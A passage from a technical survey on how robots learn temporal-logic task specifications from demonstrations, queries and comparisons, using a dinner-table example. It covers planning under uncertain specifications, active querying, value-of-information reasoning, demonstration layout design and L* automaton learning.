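An execution either satisfies a formula or does not. It is less obvious what it would mean to satisfy a distribution that puts 0.3 on φ1 and 0.7 on φ2. Shah, Li and Shah (2020), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, offer four answers. Let r(φ) be 1 if φ accepts the execution and −1 if φ rejects it. The robot then looks for the execution with the highest score under one of these criteria:

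- Most likely: r(φ*), where φ* is the formula with the highest probability.
- Maximum coverage: Σ r(φ), summed over all candidates and ignoring their probabilities.
- Minimum regret: Σ P(φ) r(φ), summed over all candidates.
- Chance constrained: the same weighted sum, but only over the likeliest formulas, added one at a time until their total probability reaches 1 − δ. The planner's designer chooses δ, the tolerated risk.

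The table scores two executions under the original priors. The formulas disagree only on the run with the bowl alone, which φ1 rejects.

| Criterion | Bowl only | Plate, then bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum coverage | 0 | 2 |
| Minimum regret | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A robot that follows the most likely formula is indifferent between the two runs, and so is one that tolerates a 30% risk, since φ2 alone reaches the required probability of 0.7. Robots that use the other criteria lay the plate first. These preferences can change abruptly. After two demonstrations, φ1 becomes the more likely formula, and the score of "bowl only" under the most-likely criterion drops from 1 to −1. Under minimum regret, the score falls more gradually, from 0.4 to 0.08 and then to −0.26.

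"Minimum regret" is a slightly misleading name. If p is the probability that the person would accept the run, the score is 2p − 1, so the criterion picks the run most likely to be acceptable. "Chance constrained" also overstates the guarantee. The robot maximises a weighted sum over the formulas it has kept, and if those formulas conflict it will violate some of them, so the real risk of failure can exceed δ.

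Shah and colleagues recommend maximum coverage when the formulas come from different experts and minimum regret when they come from demonstrations. They suggest the other two criteria when a few formulas hold most of the probability and computing time is limited.

### Turning the belief into an ordinary planning problem

All four scores depend on the whole execution, so the planner needs extra memory in its state, like the memory a reward machine provides for a single task. Shah and colleagues progress every candidate at once and store the resulting formulas in a tuple, one per candidate.

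For the dinner table, the tuple is a pair. φ1 has four possible progressed forms and φ2 has three, which would make 12 pairs, but a search outward from the starting pair reaches only five. Some combinations are impossible, for example because no run can satisfy φ1 and break φ2.

| What remains of φ1 and φ2 | How the robot gets there | Reward under minimum regret |
|---|---|---|
| φ1, φ2 | Starting point | 0 |
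| φ2, φ2 | Plate down | 0 |
| G ¬Fork, G ¬Fork | Plate, then bowl | 1.0 |
| false, G ¬Fork | Bowl first | 0.4 |
| false, false | Fork down | −1.0 |

The last three pairs are terminal. The robot receives its reward on reaching one of them, and the task is over.

This scheme needs formulas whose outcome becomes clear after finitely many steps, so Shah and colleagues restrict the candidates to the Obligation class. Their formulas join a "safe" part and a "co-safe" part with "and". A finite stretch of behaviour is enough to show that a run has broken a safe formula, such as G ¬Fork, or fulfilled a co-safe one, such as F Bowl. Every candidate of this form therefore progresses to true, to false, or to a safe remainder that the robot only has to avoid breaking, and its automaton is deterministic. Over infinite traces, G F Bowl is neither safe nor co-safe. However often the bowl has appeared, it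 might never appear again, so there is no moment at which to give the reward. With LTLf the planner would not need this restriction, but it would need an explicit "stop" action to mark the end.

The compiled reward differs from the criterion in one detail. It gives 0 to a robot that does nothing, because the robot never reaches a terminal pair, whereas the criterion would give this empty run −1 because both formulas reject it.

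The last step combines the tuple with the environment to form a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard form of problem for reinforcement learning. Each state records where the objects are and what remains of each formula. An action changes the table, the new table determines which propositions are true, and their truth values determine how the tuple progresses. The effect of an action on the table does not depend on the tuple, and the rules for updating the tuple are known, so the learner can replay one real movement as if it had happened with every other possible tuple. In the experiments, this made learning faster and more consistent across training runs.

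In the worst case, the number of tuples grows exponentially with the number of candidates, but overlap between the candidates keeps the number manageable. For the eight-piece table, Shah and colleagues compiled a belief over 25 formulas into 3,025 tuples. The most likely formula alone had 193 states, and 25 unrelated formulas of that size would give around 10^57 combinations. The table has 256 configurations, one for each subset of pieces in place, so the full problem had 774,400 states.

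### What the robot did

The belief in that experiment came from 30 human demonstrations. The true rule ranked only fourth among the 25 formulas. It required the dinner plate, small plate and bowl to be placed in that order, because they stack, and allowed the other five pieces to be placed at any point, which gives 8!/3! = 6,720 valid orders. A simulated robot, whose actions succeeded 80% of the time, learned one policy for each of four settings. Shah and colleagues then ran each policy 20 times on a real robot arm and 20,000 times in simulation.

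| Criterion | Formulas kept | Tuples | Violations, 20 real runs | Violations, 20,000 simulated runs | Different orders in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 0 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 0 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 0 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 8 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

When the robot committed to the single most likely formula, about half the simulated runs broke the rule. The formula lacked one of the true ordering constraints, and this failure rate is what one would expect if the robot chose the order of two pieces at random. (The count of different orders for this approach is higher than 6,720 because many of them were invalid.) The belief as a whole was 85% similar to the truth by the usual measure, the share of clauses in common, but one missing clause can matter far more than such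 a figure suggests.

The row for δ = 0.3 is more surprising, because this setting kept only the top three formulas, which did not include the true one, and still went wrong just 13 times. Satisfying several wrong formulas together can be enough to satisfy the true one, and here the second or third formula presumably contained the constraint that the first lacked.

The last column shows that this safety makes the robot's behavior less varied. In 20,000 runs, the minimum-regret robot produced 1,962 different orders, while a robot choosing at random among the valid orders would have produced about 6,400. Some of that narrowness may come from the way the policy was trained, but the order of the rows fits the explanation that each additional candidate adds constraints and the robot obeys them all.

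### The price of hedging

In their 2018 paper, Shah and colleagues were not very concerned about unnecessary ordering constraints, reasoning that these restrict the robot without making it do anything wrong. In 2020, Shah and colleagues treated this loss of flexibility as a reason to ask questions.

Minimum regret favors hedging so readily because the score includes no penalty for extra work. If φ1 has any probability, plate-then-bowl scores higher than the bowl alone. Only discounting, which makes later rewards worth less, discourages the extra step. Shah and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95 in their small synthetic tests, so a reward loses 5% of its value for each step it is delayed. With that factor, and actions that always succeed, the robot would lay an unneeded plate whenever φ1 had a probability above 2.5%.

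In one of those synthetic tests, an agent had to avoid one corner of a small map and visit one of the other three. The probabilities that the person meant each of those three corners were 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35. Under minimum regret and maximum coverage, the agent visited all three every time. With δ = 0.3, it dropped the least likely corner and visited the other two. Whichever corner the person meant, at least half of the agent's visits were unnecessary.

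Extra constraints can also stall a robot. On the real table, if someone hid a piece from the arm's camera, the robot placed everything else and then waited for the piece to reappear. Waiting is sensible when the piece is required, but it delays the task needlessly if the piece is needed only to satisfy an unlikely candidate specification.

All this assumes that some run satisfies every candidate. When the candidates conflict, no run does, and the choice of criterion determines which ones the robot violates. In another synthetic test, two formulas with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15 forbade a certain corner, and a third with probability 0.8 required it. Maximum coverage avoided the corner because that satisfied two formulas instead of one, which gave it an 80% chance of being wrong. Minimum regret went to the corner and had a 20% chance of being wrong. Better planning can't lower that 20%,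 because the robot lacks information about what the person wants.

### When a question is worth more

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, give a rule for deciding between asking and acting. The assistant works out how well it could do after each possible answer, averages over the answers, and subtracts the cost of the question:

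value of asking = Σ P(answer) × (best expected score after that answer) − cost

The assistant asks a question only if it expects to do better by asking than by taking the best action available now. Its belief is over intentions written in ordinary language, but the same rule applies to a belief over formulas.

With the conflicting corners, an agent that acts now under minimum regret scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If it first asked one question, whether the disputed corner is allowed, it could score 1 whatever the answer, because one run can satisfy both of the formulas that forbid that corner. The question is therefore worth asking if the penalty for asking is below 0.4.

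For φ1 and φ2, by contrast, the learner can already score 1.0 by laying the plate and then the bowl, and no answer can raise that score. Asking about the bowl-first run therefore has no value, although the answer would resolve 0.88 bits of uncertainty, close to the maximum for a yes-or-no question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues likewise object that choosing questions by information gain rewards a learner for finding things out whether or not they affect what it does next.

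The question has value once hedging lowers the score. Suppose an unneeded plate lowers it by c. Plate-then-bowl then has an expected score of 1 − 0.7c, and asking first is worth 0.7c. (This value levels off at 0.6, because beyond that point the robot would do better to skip the plate and risk being wrong.) With c = 0.1, the question is worth only 0.07 for one dinner, which may not justify interrupting anybody. Over a hundred dinners, asking once is worth 7, but a planner that looks only one task ahead will miss this gain.

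Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their rule on household planning tasks, with a language model playing the user. Their assistant satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and it asked roughly one-fifth as many questions as that model. In a separate question-answering test where the user could easily correct a wrong answer, the assistant often calculated that asking first had no advantage over answering and waiting to be corrected.

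*MIGU* (Lu, Xiao and Hsu, 2026) uses a similar calculation for a robot that has to work out which object a person is pointing at. The robot shortlists the most likely objects until they cover 90% of the belief, the same cut-off as the chance-constrained criterion with δ = 0.1. It then compares the value of fetching the top one with the value of asking a yes-or-no question about, say, its colour. Because the robot commits to one object, its chance of success is the probability of its best guess. Specifications, however, can overlap, and a planner that overlooked this would ask too often. It would put the chance of success at 0.7, the probability of φ2, and accept a penalty of up to 0.3 for an answer that plate-then-bowl makes unnecessary.

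### Questions that a sensor can answer

Several later planners also carry a belief through a temporal-logic task, but in most of them the uncertainty is about something other than what the person wants. In *Reinforcement Learning of Action and Query Policies with LTL Instructions* (Hatanaka, Yamashina and Matsubara, 2023), the robot knows the formula but has an unreliable event detector. If the instruction is "a and then b, or c and then d", and the detector assigns 80% probability to a and 20% to c, the robot holds a belief over two progressed formulas, one that b would complete and another that d would complete. It also learns when to consult the detector, since a bad reading can make its belief less accurate. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026), the agent keeps a belief over the states of one reward machine and learns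 a new machine when a run no longer seems to fit the current one. In *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments* (Taheri and Aksaray, 2025), the formula is fixed and the uncertainty is about where its regions lie on the map.

Uncertainty about what happened can look mathematically identical to uncertainty about the specification. If a camera image leaves it unclear whether the plate was down when the bowl landed, a robot that knows the rule is φ1 must divide its belief between G ¬Fork and false, the same pair as in the fourth row of the compilation table. A better camera angle could resolve that uncertainty. But the robot can learn whether its owner cares about the order only from the owner, not from anything it sees while laying the table. This is why the belief in the 2020 planner stays fixed throughout a run, as Hatanaka and colleagues point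 out.

*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robots and software agents, adds that a robot deciding whether to act or ask should consider whether it can undo the action, and that it can try something doubtful if it can. This advice is harder to apply when the task depends on history. Lifting a bowl off the table restores the table exactly, but if placing the bowl there broke φ1, the run still violates φ1. A robot in doubt about an ordering rule should therefore ask before it makes the first move that any serious candidate specification forbids, even if the move looks harmless.

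## Letting the robot perform the execution it is unsure about

In the method that Shah and colleagues proposed in 2020, the robot first forms an initial belief about the task from two demonstrations. It then works out which execution it can classify least confidently, performs it in front of the teacher and asks whether it was acceptable. Shah and colleagues knew of no earlier system that learned history-dependent tasks from both demonstrations and a teacher's verdicts.

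### Choosing how the run should end

Machine-learning researchers call this principle uncertainty sampling. The learner asks about the item whose label its current model predicts least confidently. For a yes-or-no label, that is the item whose probability of "yes" is closest to one half.

There are usually too many executions to compare one by one, but the compiled belief from the previous section lets the learner compare terminal tuples instead. Every completed execution ends in a terminal tuple, and all executions that end in the same tuple have the same probability p of being acceptable. The minimum-regret reward is 2p − 1, which is 0 when the learner is most unsure (p = 0.5), so the learner selects the terminal tuple whose reward is closest to 0.

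To get the robot to the selected tuple, the learner replaces the rewards, giving 1 for that tuple, 0 for any tuple on a path to it, and −1 for every other tuple. It then trains a policy on the new rewards. Unlike a distinguishing trace, which is a fixed list of steps, a policy also covers what to do when an action fails, for example when the gripper misses the bowl. However, the learner has to train a new policy for each new question.

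For the dinner table, with probabilities of 0.3 for φ1 and 0.7 for φ2, there are three possible endings:

| Ending | Usual reward | Probability of acceptance | Reward when asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, then bowl | 1.0 | 1 | −1 |
| Bowl first | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Fork down | −1.0 | 0 | −1 |

The robot places only the bowl. It would also incur a penalty of 1 if it laid the plate first, even though the run wouldn't be over, because φ1 and φ2 agree on every way it could continue from there.

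Either answer nearly settles whether φ1 is the right formula. If ε, the weight for a formula that contradicts a label, is set to an illustrative 0.01, a "yes" lowers the probability of φ1 from 0.3 to about 0.001, and a "no" raises it to 0.98. The "no" supports φ1 because φ1 is the stricter rule.

Different runs can end in the selected tuple, so the tuple doesn't determine what the teacher will see. "Bowl only" and "bowl, then plate" both end in it, since φ1 rejects both runs and φ2 accepts both. A teacher who wants both objects on the table in any order would reject the first run and accept the second. The robot would then become confident in φ1 or φ2 depending on which run it performed, and either conclusion would be wrong. The selection rule, as written, also ignores the environment. It considers every tuple that some sequence of propositions could produce, including any the robot cannot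 reach.

The update also misapplies the size principle, which favours stricter formulas and assumes that the teacher picked the example from among the acceptable runs. When the robot asks a question, it picks the run and the teacher only judges it, yet the update weights the formulas as if the teacher had picked the run. If the robot lays the plate and then the bowl, and the teacher says "yes", φ1 rises from 0.3 to 0.46, although both rules predicted that answer. Uncertainty sampling avoids this run, but in a larger set of candidates, formulas that predicted the verdict correctly still gain or lose weight relative to one another according to their number of clauses.

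### Low entropy and wrong beliefs

Shah and colleagues first tested the method in a simulation with up to five waypoints and five threats. The robot could choose to visit any of these ten places, and the target formula determined which orders were admissible. In each run, the program drew a new target and generated two demonstrations that satisfied it. Learning then continued under one of three protocols:

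- Active: the robot performed between one and six queries chosen by uncertainty sampling, and received a correct verdict on each.
- Random: the robot asked for the same number of verdicts, but on runs made of random actions.
- Batch: the robot received further demonstrations instead of verdicts, so that the total number of executions was the same.

There were 200 runs for each number of queries, and the final belief in each run was measured in two ways. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, so a low value means the robot is confident. Similarity is the share of clauses that a candidate has in common with the target, averaged over the belief. It reaches 1 when the robot is certain of the right formula.

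Entropy fell under all three protocols as executions accumulated. It fell most slowly under Random, as expected, because most random runs are uninformative. Of the 16 possible runs at the dinner table, only the two that place the bowl first and never touch the fork separate φ1 from φ2. Active and Batch ended with about the same entropy, so by that measure alone, Active has no clear advantage over further demonstrations by a person.

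Active had the highest median similarity, however, and its lead grew with the number of executions. Batch was about as confident as Active but further from the truth. *Interactive Robot Training for Temporal Tasks*, by Shah and Shah, had found the same pattern in an earlier pilot of 200 trials. The pilot also included a fourth protocol, in which the robot built its queries by modifying only the most likely formula. That protocol left the belief more spread out than Active did, which is a reason to compute the query from the whole belief.

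Shah and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, their name for the effect of repeated demonstrations described earlier. Suppose the target is "visit A and B, in any order", and the demonstrator always visits A first. If the robot initially gives equal probability to the target and a stricter candidate that adds "A before B", eight demonstrations leave it 99.6% sure of the stricter one.

A robot that stops after two demonstrations has odds of only 4 to 1 for the strict candidate. Again with ε at 0.01, if it then visits B first and the teacher accepts the run, the odds become 100 to 1 against that candidate. The entropy is low in both cases.

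This explanation holds only if the demonstrator repeats the same order. Five waypoints form ten pairs, and if the simulated teacher visited them in random orders, an average of 2.5 pairs would appear in the same order in all three demonstrations by chance. With eight demonstrations, the average would be below 0.1, so the extra demonstrations alone would have removed most of the spurious constraints. Shah and colleagues do not report how often the demonstrations followed the same order, and they present confirmation bias only as a possible explanation.

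### Twenty-seven people and a dinner table

The user study used a real robot arm and five objects: a dinner plate, a small plate, a bowl, a fork and a knife. Shah and colleagues recruited 18 people to teach the robot in person, but a hardware failure ended three of those sessions. The study then moved online because of the pandemic, and 12 more people gave demonstrations by commanding the robot over a video link.

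All 15 in-person participants and six of the remote ones taught Task 1, which was to put all five objects on the table. The dinner plate, small plate and bowl had to go down in that order, and the fork and knife could go down at any point. The other six remote participants taught Task 2, which required the dinner plate and then the bowl, made the fork and knife optional, and forbade the small plate. Each person gave two demonstrations and judged three queries, each after the robot had finished performing it. The robot then performed three test runs.

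| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 6 |
| Most likely formula was exactly right | 14 | 2 |
| Most likely formula was one clause off | 4 | 2 |
| Most likely formula was further off | 3 | 2 |
| Median similarity of the belief to the target | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Participants who saw a wrong test run | 0 | 0 |

The median similarity over both tasks was 0.83. The robot's most probable formula was wrong for 11 of the 27 participants, but every test run was correct.

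These results are compatible because the count of exact formulas considers only the likeliest candidate, whereas the robot planned its test runs under minimum regret, using its whole belief over candidate formulas. If the likeliest formula lacked an order constraint, another candidate could supply it, as happened with the eight-piece table described earlier.

An unnecessary clause in a formula is harmless in this kind of test. Task 1 has 20 valid orders, and a rule that also required the fork before the knife would still allow ten of them, all acceptable. On Task 2, a robot that wrongly believed the fork was compulsory would lay it every time and never receive a complaint. The mistake would matter only if the fork were missing or someone wanted the table laid quickly.

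The test was also small, with three runs for each of 27 people, or 81 in total. If the runs were independent, the bound used earlier for random tests would put the failure rate below 3.7% with 95% confidence. But each person's three runs came from the same belief. If we count people instead of runs, about a tenth of such sessions could still produce a robot that makes mistakes.

The study had no group whose robot asked random questions, and no group that gave five demonstrations and answered no questions. It therefore shows that ordinary people can teach the robot with five executions, but the evidence that well-chosen queries help comes from the simulation. The participants also taught rules that the experimenters had given them, whereas someone at home might not have decided whether the fork is optional until the robot leaves it out.

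### When an even chance makes a poor question

Researchers who study preference queries, in which a robot shows a person two trajectories and asks which is better, have found a weakness in choosing questions by uncertainty alone. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes one such method, volume removal, which prioritises questions whose possible answers are equally likely. This method can choose two trajectories that are almost indistinguishable. The robot then can't predict the answer simply because the person can't tell them apart.

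Information gain corrects for this. The version in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) subtracts the person's own uncertainty from the robot's:

gain = H(answer) − average over candidates of H(answer, if that candidate is the target)

H is the entropy of the answer in bits. The first term is high when the robot can't predict the person's answer. The second is high when the person would be unsure how to answer even with a definite target in mind.

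Shah and colleagues assume that the teacher's verdicts are always correct. Each candidate then determines the verdict, so the second term of the information gain is zero and the gain is largest when the probability of acceptance is one half. Uncertainty sampling and information gain therefore lead to the same run.

Uncertainty sampling and expected information gain can favor different questions once people make mistakes, especially if some runs are harder to judge than others. Suppose the robot can ask about a long, fiddly run with a 50% chance of being acceptable, which the teacher would misjudge one time in five, or a simple run with a 70% chance, which the teacher would misjudge one time in fifty. Uncertainty sampling chooses the long run, even though its expected information gain is only 0.28 bits, compared with 0.75 bits for the simple one.

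The robot can also make a question easier by explaining what it is trying to learn. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studied a robot learning to carry a mug of coffee past a laptop and a person. Its initial belief came from demonstrations that neglected one feature of the task, such as the distance to the laptop. The robot discarded what it had inferred about that feature, chose preference queries by information gain, and in some conditions told people which feature to attend to.

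Twelve participants answered ten queries per task in each condition. Resetting the belief and adding the explanation each improved the learned reward, and the two together worked best. With the explanation, average workload scores fell from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale, but some participants disliked having to ignore the other features. In simulations where only one feature had been neglected, performance eventually declined if the robot kept directing attention to that feature, because the answers no longer showed how to balance it against the others.

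Their rewards add up features along a path and can't express an order rule, so the result applies to specifications only by analogy. But an explanation might still help with the dinner-table query, where a teacher who sees the robot lay only the bowl may object that the plate is missing. If the robot says it is unsure whether the plate has to come first, the teacher can answer that question instead.

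The robot can recover from a wrong verdict, because ε keeps every candidate's probability above zero. Suppose the target is φ2 and the teacher rejects the bowl-first run by mistake, which raises the probability of φ1 to 0.98. The bowl-first ending now has a 2% chance of being acceptable, while the chances for the other two endings are still exactly 0 and 100%, so the robot asks about the bowl-first run again. A correct answer brings φ1 back down to 0.11. With many candidates and only three questions, however, the robot may never ask again about the run that the teacher misjudged.

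### The cost of performing a bad run

If the robot's probabilities are accurate, about half of the runs it performs with a 50% chance of being acceptable will be unacceptable. That is tolerable with a bowl on an empty table but may not be with a hot pan or a sharp knife. Sobti, Shome and Kavraki (2023) point out in *Efficient Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Human Demonstrations using Experiment Design* that the method of Shah and colleagues requires that negative examples be safe to perform.

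A safety filter would remove the dangerous runs, but also much of the information. Merker and colleagues note that a filtered robot shows people only acceptable behaviour, and cite work finding that reward models calibrated on such data overrate the behaviour people reject. Learning a specification this way would resemble learning from demonstrations alone, where the robot sees no examples that could eliminate a rule that is too loose.

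Merker and colleagues avoided the danger by showing the queries in simulation. When they later used a real arm to carry a knife around a kitchen, the arm performed only the final trajectories. Roy and Huang's method requires no execution at all, because the teacher labels a written trace. A temporal-logic learner loses no information this way as long as the trace contains every proposition that matters. However, a live run lets the teacher notice something that the propositions leave out, such as a plate that is in place but upside down.

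Another option is to penalize the robot for asking questions. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) includes a baseline that chooses among actions such as asking about a preference and asking for a demonstration of a skill. It scores each action by the information it is expected to provide, minus a multiple of the action's penalty. Somebody has to set that multiple, because bits of information and minutes of a person's time have no common unit. The value-of-information rule from the previous section avoids this problem if the penalty for asking is in the same units as the task score.

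Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, also allow for a person not answering. Their robot, tested in simulation, learns to avoid unsafe side effects. It first selects critical states to ask about, then picks a form of feedback for them by weighing the information it would provide, its cost and the chance of a reply.

### Changing the room in which people demonstrate

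Sobti and colleagues have the person perform the task instead of the robot, and the learner chooses the environment. People who face the same layout ten times tend to do the same thing each time. Moving the objects changes which order is convenient, and a demonstrator who doesn't care about the order will probably switch to the new one.

At the dinner table, the learner could put the bowl within reach and the plate in the next room. A teacher with φ1 in mind would have to fetch the plate, while one with φ2 in mind would probably lay only the bowl, which almost rules out φ1.

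Their experiments used a two-dimensional map with four coloured goals and two forbidden regions. Even with coarse placement, six regions can be arranged in about 53 billion ways, so the learner can't evaluate every layout. It constructs one instead:

1. It shows random layouts until it is fairly confident which regions are goals and which are forbidden.
2. It ranks the pairwise orders in its belief by how well the demonstrations support them, such as "red before blue".
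3. It reverses the best-supported order, then the next, and continues until the reversals contradict one another or a random draw tells it to stop.
4. It picks a sequence of goals that fits the reversed orders.
5. It places the forbidden regions, a starting point and the last goal, and computes the shortest permitted path from the start to that goal.
6. It places the other goals along the path in the chosen sequence, with a little noise.

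The shortest route then breaks the order constraint that the learner currently believes in. A demonstrator who takes this route shows that the order was only a habit.

Twenty university students with little knowledge of robotics or temporal logic steered a simulated robot with the keyboard. They worked in four groups of five, and each group had written instructions for one rule. Every student completed ten demonstrations with a fixed layout, ten with random layouts and ten with chosen layouts, 600 in total.

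When the rule fixed the order of all four goals, the three conditions did equally well, because there was only one valid order to show. When the rule allowed any order, students with a fixed layout gave very similar demonstrations, and the learner inferred constraints that didn't exist. Random layouts were much better, and chosen layouts were better still. When the rule had one order constraint, the learner failed to converge with the fixed layout and improved slowly with random layouts, but with chosen layouts its error fell quickly within ten demonstrations. Results were similar for the rule with two order constraints. Some students broke the rule by accident, which made the estimates fluctuate but didn't change this ranking.

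The learner uses only part of what a chosen layout reveals. A teacher who walks to the next room for a plate gives strong evidence that the plate matters, but Sobti and colleagues kept the 2018 demonstration work's likelihood, which ignores distance. Fetching the plate therefore only doubles the odds of φ1, just as picking up a plate already at hand would. The benefit comes mostly from people who take the shortcut and so contradict a rule that was too strict.

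Choosing the layout therefore complements having the robot perform a doubtful run. A careful teacher with φ1 in mind won't put the bowl down first in any layout, so demonstrations can't eliminate φ2, but one verdict on a bad run can. Choosing layouts also avoids having the robot do anything dangerous, but the person has to give every demonstration and someone has to rearrange the room. Sobti and colleagues compared their method only with other ways of collecting demonstrations, so it is unclear whether choosing layouts or performing doubtful runs needs fewer executions.

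*Interactive Robot Training for Complex Tasks* (Shah, 2021) lets the robot either ask for another demonstration or perform the task itself and have the result judged, whichever would refine its belief more. Having this choice helped most clearly when teachers didn't select their demonstrations to be instructive, and the robot still converged to the true specification.

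## Learning an automaton from yes-or-no answers and comparisons

The learners described so far start from a list or grammar of possible formulas and narrow it down. An older method, which Angluin (1987) called L* in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, builds the automaton state by state from the teacher's labels, so it needs no such list. The teacher answers membership queries and equivalence queries. Most later automata learners use the same kind of teacher, which *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher (Technical Report)* (2026) calls by its standard name, "minimally adequate".

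### Which histories can share a state

Suppose an agent has to reach a goal after picking up a key. Each step is either k, in which it picks up the key, or g, in which it reaches the goal. The trace kg is acceptable, but gk is not. The trace gkg is also acceptable because the agent returns to the goal with the key.

The traces k and kk leave the agent in the same position, because any continuation makes either both runs acceptable or neither. The empty trace and k differ, because adding g completes the task in only one of the two cases. Myhill and Nerode turned this idea into a definition. As *Probabilistic Bisimulation for Parameterized Anonymity and Uniformity Verification* (2025) states it, two prefixes x and y are equivalent if, for every continuation z, the target accepts xz exactly when it accepts yz.

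The smallest DFA for a target has one state for each class of equivalent prefixes. The key task has three states: no key yet, key in hand, and done. For the dinner-table rule φ1, the classes correspond to the four formulas that progression produced. L* can find these classes without being given a formula.

The labels therefore directly reflect the states of a DFA. Roy and Huang note that this connection is less direct for temporal logic, so learners of formulas need other methods. Fisman's *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* describes a similar difficulty with infinite traces, where learners can't simply rely on the match between states and classes of prefixes.

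### Filling in the table

No learner can try every continuation, so L* keeps a short list of them and treats two prefixes as equivalent until a listed continuation separates them. It records the labels in an observation table, with a row for each prefix and a column for each continuation. An entry is 1 if the teacher accepts the prefix followed by the continuation, and 0 otherwise.

The upper part of the table holds prefixes that stand for states. The lower part extends each of them by one step, to show where the transitions lead. The learner can read off an automaton once the table meets two conditions:

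- The table is closed if every row in the lower part matches some row in the upper part. If one doesn't, a transition leads to a state that the upper part lacks, and the learner moves that prefix up.
- The table is consistent if any two upper prefixes with the same row still have matching rows after the same further step. If they don't, the learner adds a column that tells them apart.

On the key task, L* proceeds like this:

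1. It asks about the empty trace, k and g, and the teacher rejects all three. Every row is the same, so the learner proposes an automaton with one state that rejects everything.
2. The teacher replies that this is wrong and gives kg as a counterexample. The learner adds k and kg to the upper part and asks about kk, kgk and kgg.
3. The empty trace and k both have the row 0, but adding g gives 0 for one and 1 for the other. The table is inconsistent, so the learner adds the continuation g as a column. This requires labels for gg, kkg, kgkg and kggg.
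4. The table is now closed and consistent. The learner proposes the three-state automaton, and the teacher confirms it.

| Part | Prefix | Followed by nothing | Followed by g | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | (empty) | 0 | 0 | no key yet |
| Upper | k | 0 | 1 | key in hand |
| Upper | kg | 1 | 1 | done |
| Lower | g | 0 | 0 | no key yet |
| Lower | kk | 0 | 1 | key in hand |
| Lower | kgk | 1 | 1 | done |
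| Lower | kgg | 1 | 1 | done |

The table contains 11 different traces. The counterexample already gave the label of one, so the teacher answers ten membership queries, plus two equivalence queries.

The second equivalence query can reveal an error that the table misses. Suppose the person wants a stricter task, in which touching the goal before having the key ruins the run for good. All 11 labels would be the same, so the learner would propose the same three-state automaton, which would now be wrong. The shortest trace that exposes the mistake is gkg, and nothing in the table prompts the learner to ask about it. If the teacher supplies gkg, the table becomes inconsistent, the learner adds the continuation kg, and a fourth state appears for runs that are already ruined. By then the table covers 27 traces.

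### How many questions L* needs

Each counterexample reveals at least one new state. If the smallest correct automaton has n states, L* therefore makes at most n − 1 wrong proposals. If the longest counterexample has m steps and there are |Σ| possible steps, the number of traces in the table is at most

(n + m(n − 1)) × (1 + |Σ|) × n

where the first two factors limit the rows and the last limits the columns. This grows in proportion to |Σ|mn². For the key task the formula gives 63, well above the 11 traces that the learner needed.

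L*'s polynomial growth is notable because finding the smallest DFA that fits a fixed set of labelled traces is NP-hard, as Rahmani and Fu (2025) recall in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*. L* avoids that problem because it chooses the traces. Newer algorithms need fewer queries. One of them, L#, outperforms L* and also has a polynomial bound. *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026) builds on L#.

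The factor |Σ| doubles with every proposition, which is a problem for robot tasks. The dinner-table task has three propositions and so eight possible steps. If the teacher's counterexamples for φ1 are first {Plate}, {Bowl} and then {Bowl}, {Plate, Bowl}, L* fills an observation table of 135 traces and makes three equivalence queries. The table isn't closed at the start, because the teacher accepts the single step {Plate, Bowl} and rejects the empty trace. Roy and Huang's learner needed about 16 labels on average for its targets, but it assumed that a short formula would describe the rule, whereas L* assumes only that some finite automaton does.

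Most of the 135 dinner traces are also impossible, because a bowl vanishes or three objects land at once. A robot that places each object at most once has only 16 possible runs.

### Which questions a person can answer

A person can label a trace, although labeling 135 of them would be tedious. Equivalence queries are harder to answer. For the last one in the stricter key task, the teacher has to read a three-state diagram and notice that the automaton can still accept a trace after an early visit to the goal. Roy and Huang address this by comparing candidate automata. A learner that kept both the three-state and the four-state automaton could find the trace gkg by itself, and the teacher would only have to label it.

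The usual substitute is random testing, which Roy and Huang use only as a final check. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* gives the number of traces needed to replace the k-th equivalence query:

(ln(1/δ) + k ln 2) / ε

This is the earlier bound for random tests, where ε is the tolerated error rate and δ is the accepted chance of a miss, plus the term k ln 2. The learner may test several automata, so this term halves the allowed chance of a miss for each successive automaton, which keeps the sum of these chances at or below δ. With ε and δ both at 5%, the two equivalence queries of the key task require up to 74 + 88 = 162 labels, compared with 11 in the table.

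Such numbers matter little when the teacher is a program. *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* tests software in this way because software often has no perfect teacher. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) applies L* to a computer model of a driver's cognition rather than a real driver, and replaces the equivalence queries with random walks. The studies of comparisons and subgoals discussed next report no human participants either.

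### What a comparison rules out

Someone who can't say whether a run was good enough may still be able to say which of two runs was better. Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, argue that people answer preference queries more accurately than membership queries, although each answer tells the learner less. (This is Ameesh Shah, a different researcher from the two Shahs of the dinner-table studies.)

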